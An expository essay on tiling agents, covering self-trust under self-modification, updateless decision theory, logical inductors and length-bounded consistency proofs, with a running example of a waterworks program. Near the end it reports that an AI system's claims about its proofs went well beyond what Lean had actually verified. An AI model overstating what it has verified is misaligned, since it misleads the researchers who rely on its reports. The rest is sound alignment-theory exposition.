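Exact self-prediction and accuracy are compatible if the reasoner does not have to be a program. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers machines that can flip coins and consult an oracle about other machines, including machines that consult the same oracle. A question consists of a fraction $p$ and a machine $M$ that outputs 0 or 1. The oracle must answer 1 if $M$ outputs 1 with probability above $p$, and 0 if that probability is below $p$. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

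The oracle's random answers prevent paradox. A machine could ask the oracle whether its own output will be 1 with probability above 0.5, then do the opposite of what the answer predicts. An oracle that answers 0 or 1 with equal probability is correct, because the machine then outputs 1 exactly half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle meets the requirement for all questions at once.

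An agent can use such an oracle to choose the better of two actions, even in a world that contains other agents like itself. Suppose opening a valve has expected utility 0.8 and leaving it closed has 0.6. The agent describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability (0.8 − 0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.6 and asks the oracle whether that probability exceeds 0.5. The oracle answers yes, so the agent opens the valve. The agent doesn't need to calculate the two utilities, because the machine only has to simulate each action once. When several such agents interact, they play a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy.

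No program can replace the oracle for all questions, because it would have to distinguish a probability slightly above 0.5 from one slightly below it, however small the gap, and the gap may depend on a computation of unknown length. Fallenstein and colleagues show how to find the answers by solving a game when there are finitely many questions, they refer only to one another, and each machine asks a limited number. With $n$ questions and at most $B$ oracle calls per machine, the game has $n(2B+1)$ players, so the game for the paradoxical machine above has three.

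Some oracles for the full set are *limit-computable*, according to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). This means a program can approximate them with guesses that converge to the right values. A predecessor using those guesses on day 400 would again have an error of unknown size.

According to the same paper, the assumption that all agents consult the same oracle is hard to justify. Suppose two pumps each run at high or low speed, and both controllers get utility 1 if the speeds match and 0 otherwise. Both controllers choose high under one reflective oracle and low under another. A predecessor that consults the first oracle would predict with certainty that its successor will choose high, and it would be wrong if the successor consulted the second.

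## An agent's trust in its own later choices

Under the Vingean principle, an agent has to trust its successor's choices without knowing what they will be. Demski and colleagues prove theorems about this trust for agents that maximize expected utility. The theorems require an unusual decision rule, because agents that follow the usual one often want to rewrite themselves.

### Deciding by the prior

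In *counterfactual mugging*, a problem that Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009, a reliable predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for 10 dollars. On tails, it pays the agent 100 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, being an agent that pays has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45 dollars. After heads, paying only loses the agent 10 dollars, so an agent that updates on the result of the flip refuses. Before the flip, that same agent would prefer to become one that pays, so its decision rule does not tile.

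Agents that reason with a logical inductor can have the same problem. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017), Garrabrant considers an agent that can keep secrets better by acting the same whether or not it knows one. It may want to commit now to taking 5 dollars, although it knows it will take 10 when the time comes.

Wei Dai's *updateless decision theory* (UDT), proposed in 2009, removes the conflict by evaluating every action with the agent's original beliefs, its *prior*. The first version, UDT 1.0, responds to an observation $o$ with

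$$\pi^*(o)=\operatorname*{argmax}_{a\in A_o} E\big(u\mid \pi^*(o)=a\big).$$

Here $A_o$ is the set of available actions, $u$ is the agent's utility and $E$ is the expectation under the prior. The condition means "I respond to $o$ with $a$". In the mugging, the agent pays because paying on heads has the higher expected utility under the prior.

UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, so its responses can be poorly coordinated. Suppose an agent presses a red or green button twice and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If its prior gives an 80% chance that the other press is red, then red has an expected payoff of $4 and green $2, so it presses red both times. It would accept a modification that forced both presses to be green.

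Dai's next version, UDT 1.1, avoids this by choosing all its responses in one maximization. Demski and colleagues found the tiling theorem for this agent unsatisfying because no part of the agent has to trust another. UDT 1.0 works out each response when it needs it, so it has to trust its later choices. Demski and colleagues first prove that UDT 1.0 tiles if it never faces a coordination problem like the one with the buttons, but they call that condition a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". Their Theorem 3 requires the agent to reason about how it will choose.

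### Five assumptions and a chain of inequalities

Suppose the waterworks program follows UDT 1.0 and has two decisions to make. Today it can lower the water level in a tank or keep the tank full. Later, when a high-flow alarm sounds, it can open a bypass valve or leave it shut. The expected utilities under its prior are:

| | Bypass open | Bypass shut |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the tank | 0.90 | 0.20 |
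| Keep the tank full | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The engineer also offers a patch. If the program installs it, the program lowers the tank today, and the patch forces it to open the bypass when the alarm sounds. Theorem 3 makes five assumptions, which in this example are as follows:

1. *Limited Self-Modification*: a patch fixes the response to exactly one other observation, and that response is not itself a self-modification.
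2. *Fine-Grained Fairness*: installing the patch has the same expected utility as doing what looks the same from outside and then opening the bypass by ordinary choice. Nothing rewards or punishes the rewriting itself.
3. *Faith in Joint Argmax*: consider the pair of responses with the highest expected utility. The program can achieve at least that expected utility if it picks today's action and leaves the alarm to "whatever response belongs to the best pair".
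4. *Action Coordination*: the program is certain that the best response to the alarm, judged separately, is also the one in the best pair.
5. *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*: the program is certain that it will respond to the alarm by UDT 1.0's rule, though it need not know which response the rule will select.

Let $a_m$ be the patch, $\hat a$ the ordinary action that looks like it, and $\bar b$ the response it forces. Let $a$ range over today's ordinary actions and $b$ over responses to the alarm. The quoted expressions stand for descriptions whose values the program may not have computed. Then

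$$\begin{aligned}
E(u\mid a_m)&=E(u\mid \hat a,\bar b)\\
&\le \max_a E(u\mid a,\bar b)\\
&\le \max_{a,b}E(u\mid a,b)\\
&\le \max_a E(u\mid a,\text{“}b\text{ from the best pair”})\\
&=\max_a E(u\mid a,\text{“}b\text{ best by itself”})\\
&=\max_a E(u\mid a).
\end{aligned}$$

The first line uses Fine-Grained Fairness. The next two hold because a maximum is at least as large as any single case. The fourth line uses Faith in Joint Argmax, and the fifth uses Action Coordination. The last line drops the condition on the alarm response, which Knowledge of Decision Procedure allows because the program already expects to respond that way.

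The program therefore never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. In the example, installing the patch is worth 0.90, the same as lowering the tank and leaving the bypass to the program's later choice. The theorem still allows the program to install a patch that it considers exactly as good as its best alternative. The theorem does not cover the button problem, which violates Action Coordination because red is the best single press but green belongs to the best pair.

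### Knowing the value of an unknown choice

Faith in Joint Argmax is the assumption that a bounded reasoner is least likely to meet. Suppose the program has not yet worked out which response belongs to the best pair, and gives a 10% chance to its being "shut". If this doubt tells it nothing else about the utility, lowering the tank and leaving the bypass to the later choice is worth

$$0.9\times0.90+0.1\times0.20=0.83.$$

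The patch is still worth 0.90, so the program prefers it by 0.07. Its later choice would have been right, but the program is uncertain about the result of a maximization it has not carried out. It could do the calculation for the four entries in the table, but not for $10^{40}$ possible valve schedules.

The assumption excludes this case. The program does not have to know what it will choose later, but it must either know the exact value of that choice or overestimate it. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They call the assumption "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle", because the agent's estimates must be as good as if it knew its future actions.

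The theorem rests on other unrealistic assumptions. The prior has to assign probabilities to claims about its own expectations. Demski and colleagues suggest using the 2013 logic of Christiano and colleagues for this, but no program can run it. Every modification must also be certain to work and may change only one response, so the theorem doesn't cover a new planner that changes all the program's responses. Demski and colleagues expect to be able to relax the one-response limit considerably, but not to remove it for agents that learn. If a change permanently affects infinitely many responses, a learning agent will not have seen all its consequences at any finite time.

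### The conjecture for bounded reasoners

Demski and colleagues conjecture that Bayesian logical induction, with the extra coherence conditions they suggest, would let them adapt UDT 1.0 to agents with logical uncertainty and prove more realistic tiling results.

UDT is hard to combine with logical induction because a UDT agent keeps following its prior. An agent that always acted on a logical inductor's arbitrary early prices could make absurd choices long after it had learned better. Demski and colleagues want an agent that uses what it has since worked out, unless it has a good reason not to.

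They illustrate this with another version of the mugging, in which the coin has an unknown bias and the agent first sees some practice flips. If the predictor considers what the agent would do after seeing those same flips, the agent should use them to estimate the bias and pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over all the practice flips the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. In this example, UDT updates on the flips if and only if the predictor does. But Demski and colleagues do not yet know how to get this behavior for logical uncertainty, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation. An earlier attempt by Martín Soto and Demski produced a version of UDT but no tiling theorem.

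Demski returned to the problem in *Coherent Care* (2026), an essay he wrote while preparing his next tiling theorem. He still defends UDT but considers its need for a prior a drawback. One open question is which mathematical truths the prior should already include.

### A bound with three errors

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* (2026) is a working note that allows for errors where Theorem 3 assumes certainty. Its author is probably Eduard Kapelko, the sole author of *Cyclic Ablation* (2025), because the note appears on the website of a mathematics PhD student who signs as Ed and lists a paper on "cyclic ablation" among his projects.

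The note keeps the first two assumptions exact and proves that

$$E(u\mid a_m)\ \le\ \max_a E(u\mid a)+\varepsilon_F+\varepsilon_C+\varepsilon_K.$$

The first error, $\varepsilon_F$, is the shortfall in Faith in Joint Argmax, which was 0.07 in the example. The other two come from probabilities of failure:

- For $\varepsilon_C$, the failure is that the best response by itself differs from the one in the best pair. For each of today's actions, the note adds two probabilities of this failure, one conditional on each description of the alarm response, and then takes the largest total.
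- For $\varepsilon_K$, the failure is that the later choice does not follow UDT 1.0's rule. The note again adds two conditional probabilities, one with the rule's response included in the condition and one without it.

The proof is short and correct. The shortfall $\varepsilon_F$ enters at one step of the chain, and nothing later multiplies it. The last two steps use a lemma about two conditions, $C$ and $C'$, that pick out the same cases whenever an event $G$ holds. If utility lies between 0 and 1, then

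$$E(u\mid C)\ \le\ E(u\mid C')+P(\neg G\mid C)+P(\neg G\mid C').$$

The two expectations can differ only because of cases where $G$ fails. The bound on their difference can be tightened from the sum of the two failure probabilities to the larger of them. Let $q$ and $r$ be the probabilities that $G$ fails under $C$ and $C'$, and let $x$ be the expected utility where $G$ holds, which is the same under both conditions. Then $E(u\mid C)$ is at most $(1-q)x+q$, and $E(u\mid C')$ is at least $(1-r)x$. The difference is at most $q+x(r-q)$, which never exceeds the larger of $q$ and $r$.

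Suppose each of the three errors is 0.02. For $\varepsilon_F$, this corresponds to just under 3% doubt about the bypass. For the other two, it could mean a 1% chance of failure under each condition. The patch's value can then exceed that of the program's best ordinary action by at most 0.06. If that action is worth 0.83, the patch is worth at most 0.89. The sharper lemma reduces the last two errors to 0.01 each, which lowers this limit to 0.04.

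UDT 1.0 takes whichever action has the highest expected utility, so it installs the patch even if it prefers doing so only slightly. A designer could make the program reject any modification that seems to gain less than 0.06. But the program would then not follow UDT 1.0 exactly, so the designer would have to recalculate the errors for the new rule.

### Exact laws on the day of the decision

The three-error bound applies at a fixed stage, but its lemma requires the program's beliefs to obey the laws of probability exactly at that stage. A logical inductor's prices need to obey them only in the limit. Suppose $C$ and $C'$ are two descriptions of the same event, and that on day 400 the market gives each a probability of 0.10. If its prices do not yet reflect that the two are equivalent, it might assign an expected value of 0.09 to "the utility if $C$ happens, otherwise 0" and 0.06 to the same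 quantity for $C'$. The conditional expectations are then 0.9 and 0.6. This difference of 0.3 can occur even if the market gives $G$ no chance of failing, in which case the lemma allows no difference.

The note avoids part of this problem by starting from an inductor whose prices obey the laws for "and", "or" and "not". Those laws alone don't ensure that expected values are coherent, or that the market treats two descriptions of the same response as interchangeable. The bound therefore needs further conditions, such as the real-value coherence that Demski and colleagues suggest.

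According to the note, the program can measure every error in the bound without outside information, because each is one of its own probabilities or a difference between its own expectations. However, to measure $\varepsilon_F$ it must find the value of the best pair, which is the search it was postponing. If it can already estimate the values of the patch and all its alternatives, it can compare them directly. The bound would be more useful to a designer who could show in advance that the errors will be small, but the note tries to show this only for their long-run average.

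### Agents that test promises

The note's treatment of the average relies on a theory of agents that learn by testing advice, from *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023). In each round $t$, the agent chooses from a set of options, estimates the reward it will get as $\alpha_t$, and then receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1.

The theory assigns no reward to options that the agent did not choose. For example, option A might always give a reward of 0.5, while option B gives 1 if the agent chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. If the agent chooses A, B looks better by 0.5, but no agent can collect B's reward of 1, because choosing B reduces it to 0. Judging the agent by the reward it receives avoids this problem.

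A *hypothesis* is a rule that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* (BRIA) meets two requirements relative to a given class of hypotheses, such as all those that a program can compute within some time limit:

- *No overestimation*: the average of $\alpha_t-r_t$ over the first $T$ rounds has no positive limit. For every tolerance, it eventually stays below that tolerance.
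- *Coverage*: if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must test it by following its recommendation in some of the rounds. The hypothesis's total reward minus its total promises in those tests must fall without limit, as measured at the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, the agent can take a known payment $x_t$ or bet on a very distant binary digit of π, which pays 1 or 0. One hypothesis always recommends the payment and promises exactly $x_t$. That promise is always kept, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often, and the agent's estimate must eventually stay at $x_t$ or more. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent cannot predict the digits, this hypothesis earns about 0.50 per test, so the agent must eventually estimate at least 0.49. The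 same holds for promises closer to 0.50. Since the agent does not overestimate on average, it must earn about the larger of 0.50 and $x_t$, which requires nearly always taking the better option.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA by holding an auction among hypotheses in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its current wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and adopts the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and keeps the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so one with no wealth left can eventually bid again.

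Their theorems concern only the limit, but the auction also gives finite-time bounds. No hypothesis can go into debt, so the agent's total overestimation is at most the total allowance. In their example, hypothesis $i$ receives an allowance of $1/(n\,i^2)$ in round $n$. The total allowance over 400 rounds is about 10.8, so the average overestimate is at most 0.027 per round.

The auction also gives a date for accepting an honest hypothesis, meaning one that always keeps its promises. It never loses money by winning, so its wealth is at least its total allowance. Once that total reaches 1, it can always bid its full promise, and the agent's estimate can never again be lower. With the original allowance this takes very long for hypotheses far down the list. Paying $1/(\sqrt n\,i^2)$ instead shortens the wait but allows more overestimation:

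| Allowance | Average overestimate by round 400 | Honest hypothesis 3 accepted by about | Honest hypothesis 10 accepted by about |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/(n\,i^2)$ | at most 0.027 | round 4,550 | a round with 44 digits |
| $1/(\sqrt n\,i^2)$ | at most 0.16 | round 27 | round 2,570 |

Suppose hypothesis 3 can always keep a promise of 0.60. With the second allowance, the agent must then average a reward of at least 0.56 over the first 10,000 rounds. This rate applies only to the average reward and does not limit the loss in any particular round.

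### From low regret to trust

The note applies this theory to pairs of decisions. In each round, the program chooses a pair $c_t$, such as "lower the tank, then open the bypass", which has a fixed value $w(c_t)$. Let $v$ be the value of the best pair. For each pair there are hypotheses that recommend it and promise slightly less than its value. If the average reward from repeatedly choosing a pair approaches its value, the program cannot reject the best pair's hypotheses forever. Its estimates must eventually come close to $v$ or exceed it, and because it does not overestimate on average, so must its average reward. Therefore

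$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(v-w(c_t)\big)\to0.$$

In the waterworks table, the second-best pair is 0.10 worse than the best, so once the average loss is down to 0.01, the program has chosen a wrong pair in at most 10% of rounds. This part of the argument is sound under its assumptions. *Tiling Without Omniscience* concludes from this that the program's average preference for self-modification also tends to zero, but that inference has several gaps.

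The note treats the loss $v-w(c_t)$ as the error $\varepsilon_F$, but the loss depends on what the program does, while $\varepsilon_F$ depends on what it expects of its later choice. A program could choose the best pair in every round, and so have zero loss, but still expect only 0.60 from "whatever response belongs to the best pair". Its error $\varepsilon_F$ would then be 0.30. A good learner should eventually learn how well it chooses, but the two requirements on a BRIA don't guarantee this, because they concern only its estimate for the option it chooses.

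Unlikely actions cause another problem. The note's lemma that conditional errors shrink applies only to conditions whose probability stays above zero in the limit, but $\varepsilon_C$ and $\varepsilon_K$ are the largest errors over all of today's ordinary actions. As the program learns to lower the tank, its probability of keeping the tank full may tend to zero. Suppose that this probability is $1/n$ on day $n$, and that the program assigns probability 1 to ignoring its own rule later if it keeps the tank full. The probability that it keeps the tank full and later ignores the rule is then only $1/n$, but $\varepsilon_K$ never falls below 1 because it depends on the conditional probability.

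The note's claim also depends on how the two decisions are related. Lowering the tank is better by 0.10 whether the bypass is open or shut. But if the program believes that it will shut the bypass after lowering the tank and open it after keeping the tank full, lowering the tank is worth 0.20 and keeping the tank full is worth 0.80. The note excludes such cases by assuming that today's action carries no information about the later one, or by limiting its claim to cases where the program's chosen action is best whatever the later response.

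### Trying every pair

The program also cannot learn the value of a pair that it never tries. In the note, the program therefore commits to trying every pair infinitely often, but in a shrinking share of rounds. For example, it could experiment only in square-numbered rounds, which would give 100 experiments in 10,000 rounds, or 25 for each pair in the table. It could test the patch without installing it, because by Fine-Grained Fairness, lowering the tank and opening the bypass by ordinary choice has the same value. With this commitment, the note no longer needs any assumption about how the two decisions are related.

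One gap remains in the proof. The note assumes that the program's estimates are accurate in the rounds when it tries a pair, but its conclusion averages over all rounds, of which these experiments are a vanishing share. The gap would not arise for a program that estimates each value by averaging past rewards, because its estimate would not change between experiments. The note does not show that the prices of a logical inductor behave this way.

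The remedy also requires the same pair of decisions to recur with stable values, and it forces the program to keep making choices it has identified as bad, such as shutting the bypass during a high-flow alarm. It is unsuitable for changes that cannot be undone, and according to the note, an agent with only one decision cannot use it.

The three-error bound is therefore a theorem for coherent beliefs, but the note does not prove that the average preference for modification tends to zero. Even if it did, the guarantee would hold only on average and give no rate of convergence, so the errors could still be large on day 400. The note also assumes that predecessor and successor share one logical inductor. It leaves open the case of a successor with its own inductor, which includes a rewrite that forms beliefs in a new way.

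### Trust between separate reasoners

Demski has since worked on both the theorem's treatment of self-modification and the case of separate beliefs. In his *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026), he describes a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement on the first. The second paper gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, rather than setting aside a special class of self-modifying actions that always work. For example, opening a valve might flood the room containing the computer that runs the program.

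Abram Demski is currently studying when one logical inductor should trust another that has separate beliefs. The first represents human scientific and philosophical progress and the second represents progress in AI, according to the profile *Abram Demski* from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. To make progress on this question, Demski has given less priority to perfecting decision theory and now studies agents that update on what they learn.

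In *What comes with cheap math* (2026), Demski reports on this work with Anson Berns. They extend the results of *Deference Done Better*, a paper on when to defer to someone else's judgment, to logical inductors. This gives them an abstract criterion of trustworthiness, which they apply to particular proposals. Berns has focused on negative results and Demski on positive ones.

They did most of the mathematics with the AI system Claude Opus 4.8, which Demski asked to verify everything in the proof-checking language Lean. When he released the notes and chat transcripts, he was still working through the results and had not yet read the Lean proofs or their theorem statements. He had already found several big gaps between what the AI claimed and what Lean had verified. He also warns that the mathematical model leaves out updatelessness and does not handle self-fulfilling prophecies, in which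 a prediction helps bring about what it predicts.

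## What can be proved about a successor within a length limit

Most guarantees for logical inductors and learning agents hold only from some unknown day, but a proof's conclusion holds on the day the waterworks program finds the proof. Löb's theorem stops a proof-based predecessor from showing that everything its successor proves is true. However, the predecessor may only need to show this for proofs that the successor has time to write.

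Let $\mathrm{Con}_T(n)$ be the sentence "the theory $T$ has no proof of a contradiction that is at most $n$ symbols long". A logical inductor comes to believe such sentences by an unknown date, without proving them. If $T$ is consistent, $T$ can also prove each of them, and how much work the predecessor must do depends on the length of the shortest proof.

### How long the proof has to be

The direct method is to check that no string of up to $n$ symbols is a proof of a contradiction. If proofs consist of zeros and ones, there are about $2^{n+1}$ strings to check, so each extra symbol doubles the work. For $n=400$, only about 50 characters of ordinary text, that is roughly $5\times10^{120}$ strings.

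Harvey Friedman asked in 1979 whether $T$ has much shorter proofs of these sentences. He had shown that they need at least $n^\varepsilon$ symbols, for some $\varepsilon>0$ that depends on the theory. As Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, recounts, his own papers of 1986 and 1987 answered yes. The bounds on the shortest $T$-proof of $\mathrm{Con}_T(n)$ are:

| Theory and rules | At least | At most |
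|---|---|---|
| PA, the set theory ZF, or a theory with finitely many axioms | $n^\varepsilon$ | a polynomial in $n$ |
| A theory with finitely many axioms, plus the C-rule | a constant times $n/\log^2 n$ | a constant times $n$ |

The C-rule lets a proof go from "some $x$ has this property" to "call one such object $c$". The upper bounds for theories with finitely many axioms also require that the theory can describe finite sequences of its own objects, which even weak theories of arithmetic can do.

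For the upper bound, Pudlák uses *partial truth definitions*. By Tarski's theorem, $T$ cannot define truth for all of its own sentences, but it can define truth for sentences up to any fixed complexity. A proof of $n$ symbols contains no formula longer than $n$ symbols. So $T$ can define truth for those formulas, prove that its axioms are true and that each rule preserves truth, and conclude that every line of such a proof is true. Since "0 = 1" is false, no such proof ends with it. Pudlák's later *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) adds that a program can write these consistency proofs in polynomial time, so the predecessor need not search for them.

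The proof of the lower bound adapts Gödel's argument. Let $\delta_n$ be the sentence "this sentence has no $T$-proof of at most $n$ symbols". If $\delta_n$ had such a proof, $T$ could prove that this proof exists and so refute $\delta_n$, which would make $T$ inconsistent. So $\delta_n$ is true, and all its proofs are longer than $n$ symbols. $T$ can derive $\delta_n$ from $\mathrm{Con}_T(m)$ in a few steps, for some $m$ polynomial in $n$, so a very short proof of $\mathrm{Con}_T(m)$ would give a proof of $\delta_n$ of at most $n$ symbols, which cannot exist.

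A predecessor needs a much shorter proof of $\mathrm{Con}_T(n)$ if its own theory proves that the successor's theory $T$ is consistent. It can then substitute $n$ into the general statement, and the length of the proof grows only with the number of digits in $n$, which is 60 in binary for $n = 10^{18}$. The same argument gives another proof of Gödel's second theorem, because a theory that proved its own consistency would have proofs of its own bounded consistency statements shorter than the lower bound allows.

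Suppose the successor will write fewer than $10^{18}$ symbols in 30 years, uses the same theory as the predecessor, and both have the C-rule. If the constants in the table were 1, the lower bound on the proof's length would be about $2.8\times10^{14}$ symbols and the upper bound $10^{18}$. At a billion symbols a second, the predecessor would need between three days and 32 years to write the proof. The results do not give the constants, so they do not show whether the predecessor could finish before the successor did.

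### From consistency to safe valve settings

A consistent theory cannot prove a false claim about a simulated flood, and limited consistency rules out short proofs of false ones. Suppose the successor chooses a valve setting only after it finds a $T$-proof, at most a million symbols long, that the setting keeps chlorine under the limit in a simulated flood. If the claim were false, $T$ could refute it from the record of the simulation, say in at most a billion symbols. Together, the two proofs would give a contradiction in little more than 1.001 billion symbols. So $\mathrm{Con}_T(1.1\times10^9)$ implies that every setting the successor chooses this way keeps chlorine under the limit in its simulated flood. The predecessor can conclude this without knowing which settings the successor will choose, as the Vingean principle requires.

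$T$'s proof of $\mathrm{Con}_T(n)$ gives no new reason to trust $T$, because if $T$ had a short contradiction, it would prove every statement, including $\mathrm{Con}_T(n)$. Pudlák notes that a consistency proof is useless if it comes from a theory one does not already believe. The proof helps only a predecessor that already relies on $T$ and wants a general conclusion about a successor that also relies on $T$.

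*The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) considers Ulphia, who accepts only some system weaker than PA and wants to know whether looking for a contradiction in PA is pointless. If short proofs do not exist, as Pudlák and others conjecture, any proof she would accept rules out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself. A proof of a billion symbols would give her no assurance about contradictions of that length.

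### Successors with a stronger theory

The engineer's rewrite might reason in ZFC while the waterworks program uses PA. The method of partial truth definitions then fails, because PA cannot prove that the axioms of ZFC are true. For a successor whose theory is $T$ plus the axiom "$T$ is consistent", the only known $T$-proofs of finite consistency check every candidate proof of a contradiction and have exponential length.

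In 1986, Pudlák conjectured that this difficulty is unavoidable in general, meaning that for every theory $S$ there is a consistent theory $T$ such that no polynomial in $n$ bounds the length of the shortest $S$-proofs of $\mathrm{Con}_T(n)$. A stronger conjecture is that this happens whenever $T$ proves $S$ consistent. Pudlák supports the choice of that condition by showing that if every theory had polynomial-length proofs of finite consistency for itself plus its own consistency statement, it would also have them for the theory reached by repeating that addition any fixed number of times.

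A theory can have short proofs of a successor's finite consistency even when the successor is stronger. Pavel Hrubeš found that every theory with finitely many axioms has a true sentence it cannot prove that can be added as an axiom, with the old theory still having polynomial proofs of the new one's finite consistency. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) gives a more natural example. PA cannot prove a certain weakened statement of its own consistency, but it has polynomial proofs of the finite consistency of PA plus that statement. But *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) shows that if Pudlák's first conjecture is true, every theory that proves only truths lacks polynomial proofs of finite consistency for some successor that adds just one true axiom, which states that some other theory is consistent.

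Jan Krajíček and Pudlák showed in 1989 that the first conjecture is true exactly when there is no optimal proof system for propositional tautologies, the formulas that are true whatever truth values their variables take. A *proof system* is an efficient method of checking proofs that accepts proofs of all tautologies and of nothing else. It is *optimal* if its proofs are at most polynomially longer than those of any other system.

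Suppose first that an optimal system $P$ exists. For each $n$, one can write $\mathrm{Con}_T(n)$ as a tautology stating that no string of up to $n$ bits is a $T$-proof of a contradiction. Some proof system takes these tautologies as axioms, so $P$ must have polynomial-length proofs of them. Now let $S$ be basic arithmetic plus the axiom "everything $P$ proves is a tautology". For every consistent $T$, one can check the $P$-proof in $S$ and conclude $\mathrm{Con}_T(n)$.

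Conversely, suppose that some $S$ has polynomial proofs of finite consistency for every consistent theory. Then the proof system in which a proof of a formula is an $S$-proof that the formula is a tautology is optimal. To compare it with another proof system $Q$, let $T$ be basic arithmetic plus "everything $Q$ proves is a tautology". If $Q$ proved a formula that some assignment made false, $T$ could prove both facts and derive a contradiction in polynomial length. $S$ has a short proof that no such contradiction exists, so for any formula $Q$ proves, $S$ has a short proof that it is a tautology.

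A proof of the conjecture that no optimal proof system exists would also show that P does not equal NP, meaning that a computer cannot quickly find every answer it can quickly check. If P equaled NP, some proof system would have short proofs of all tautologies and would therefore be optimal.

The conjecture remains open. *The SPARSE-Relativization Framework and Applications to Optimal Proof Systems* (2026) lists the existence of an optimal proof system among its main open questions. According to *Recursive Jump Operators and Optimal Proof Systems* (2026), proving that one exists would require more than arguments that still work when every program can consult the same oracle. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. But the Oxford researcher Varun Kanade thinks P versus NP itself still needs new methods, 张 reports in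 *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026).

Even a proof of the conjecture would not settle what the waterworks program can prove on day 400. The conjecture requires only that, for each polynomial, the lengths exceed it at some values of $n$, which may be very large. For example, $n^{\log_2\log_2 n}$ eventually outgrows every polynomial, but it is still below $n^5$ when $n$ is a billion. The conjecture could therefore be true even if PA had a manageable proof that ZFC yields no contradiction within a billion symbols.

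### Löb's theorem with a length limit

$\Box_m\varphi$ means "$\varphi$ has a proof of at most $m$ symbols". For any particular $\varphi$ and $m$, PA proves $\Box_m\varphi\to\varphi$. If there is such a proof, PA proves $\varphi$. If there is none, this can be proved in PA by checking every candidate, or much faster with a partial truth definition. So a fixed limit removes the Löbian obstacle in its original form, and a predecessor can show that everything its successor proves within $m$ symbols is true.

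The predecessor may need more than $m$ symbols to do so, which matters if the predecessor also has a limit. Suppose that approving a successor with limit $m$ takes $10m$ symbols. A predecessor with a limit of $10^{18}$ can then approve a successor with a limit of at most $10^{17}$, and after 15 handovers the limit is down to 1,000. If approval takes $m^2$ symbols, three handovers reduce the limit from $10^{18}$ to about 178. Pudlák's bounds leave open whether a theory with the C-rule could avoid this decline, since the lower bound of $n/\log^2 n$ is below $n$.

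A predecessor might instead look for one proof that covers every limit at once. Critch (2019), in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb’s Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion*, gives a theorem that restricts such proofs. Let $p[k]$ be a statement about the number $k$, and let $\mathcal E(m)$ bound the number of symbols needed to prove that a given proof of $m$ symbols exists. Let $f$ be an increasing computable function with

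$$f(k)\succ\mathcal E(O(\lg k)),$$

where $\lg$ is the logarithm to base 2. This growth condition, which Critch (2016) used in the preprint, means that for every constant $c$, $f(k)$ exceeds $\mathcal E(c\lg k)$ once $k$ is large enough. Suppose the theory proves, as one general statement, that

$$\Box_{f(k)}\,p[k]\to p[k]\quad\text{for every }k\text{ above some fixed }k_1.$$

By Critch's theorem, it then also proves, again as one general statement, that $p[k]$ is true for every $k$ above some number $k_2$.

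When checking a proof takes a number of symbols proportional to its length, $f$ only has to grow faster than every constant multiple of $\lg k$. The functions $k$, $\sqrt k$ and $(\lg k)^2$, rounded to whole numbers, all grow fast enough, but $5\lg k$ does not.

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), which Critch wrote with Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, restates the condition for this case but requires $f(k)$ to exceed only *some* positive multiple of $\lg k$, which is too weak. Suppose the multiple is so small that a proof of $f(k)$ symbols is too short to contain the digits of $k$, and let $p[k]$ be the false statement "$k\neq k$". No proof of $p[k]$ fits within the limit, so the theory can prove the premise, but the conclusion is false. The paper's theorems mostly use $f(k)=k$, so this slip does not affect them.

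The proof follows Löb's, with a count of symbols at each step. Let $g$ be a function that grows faster than $\lg k$ but slowly enough that $g(k)+\mathcal E(g(k))$, plus any fixed multiple of $\lg k$, eventually stays below $f(k)$. Let $\psi[k]$ be a sentence equivalent to "if $\psi[k]$ has a proof of at most $g(k)$ symbols, then $p[k]$".

1. Suppose $\psi[k]$ has a proof of at most $g(k)$ symbols. Checking it yields a proof, at most $\mathcal E(g(k))$ symbols long, that it exists. Together the two prove $p[k]$ within $f(k)$ symbols, if $k$ is large.
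2. By the premise, $p[k]$ is then true. So if $\psi[k]$ has a proof of at most $g(k)$ symbols, then $p[k]$, which is what $\psi[k]$ states.
3. The theory has now proved $\psi[k]$ for all large $k$ in one proof of fixed length. Applying it to a particular $k$ adds a number of symbols proportional to $\lg k$, so for large $k$ the result fits within $g(k)$ symbols.
4. The theory can verify this too, and so it proves $p[k]$.

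The theorem does not give a value for $k_2$. Suppose, for illustration, that the fixed proof in step 3 has a million symbols, that checking a proof takes ten times its length, and that each binary digit of $k$ adds 100 symbols wherever the argument uses $k$. With $f(k)=k$ and $g(k)=k/12$, the argument then works once $k$ is at least about 12 million. *Math for AI safety* asks for the actual constants.

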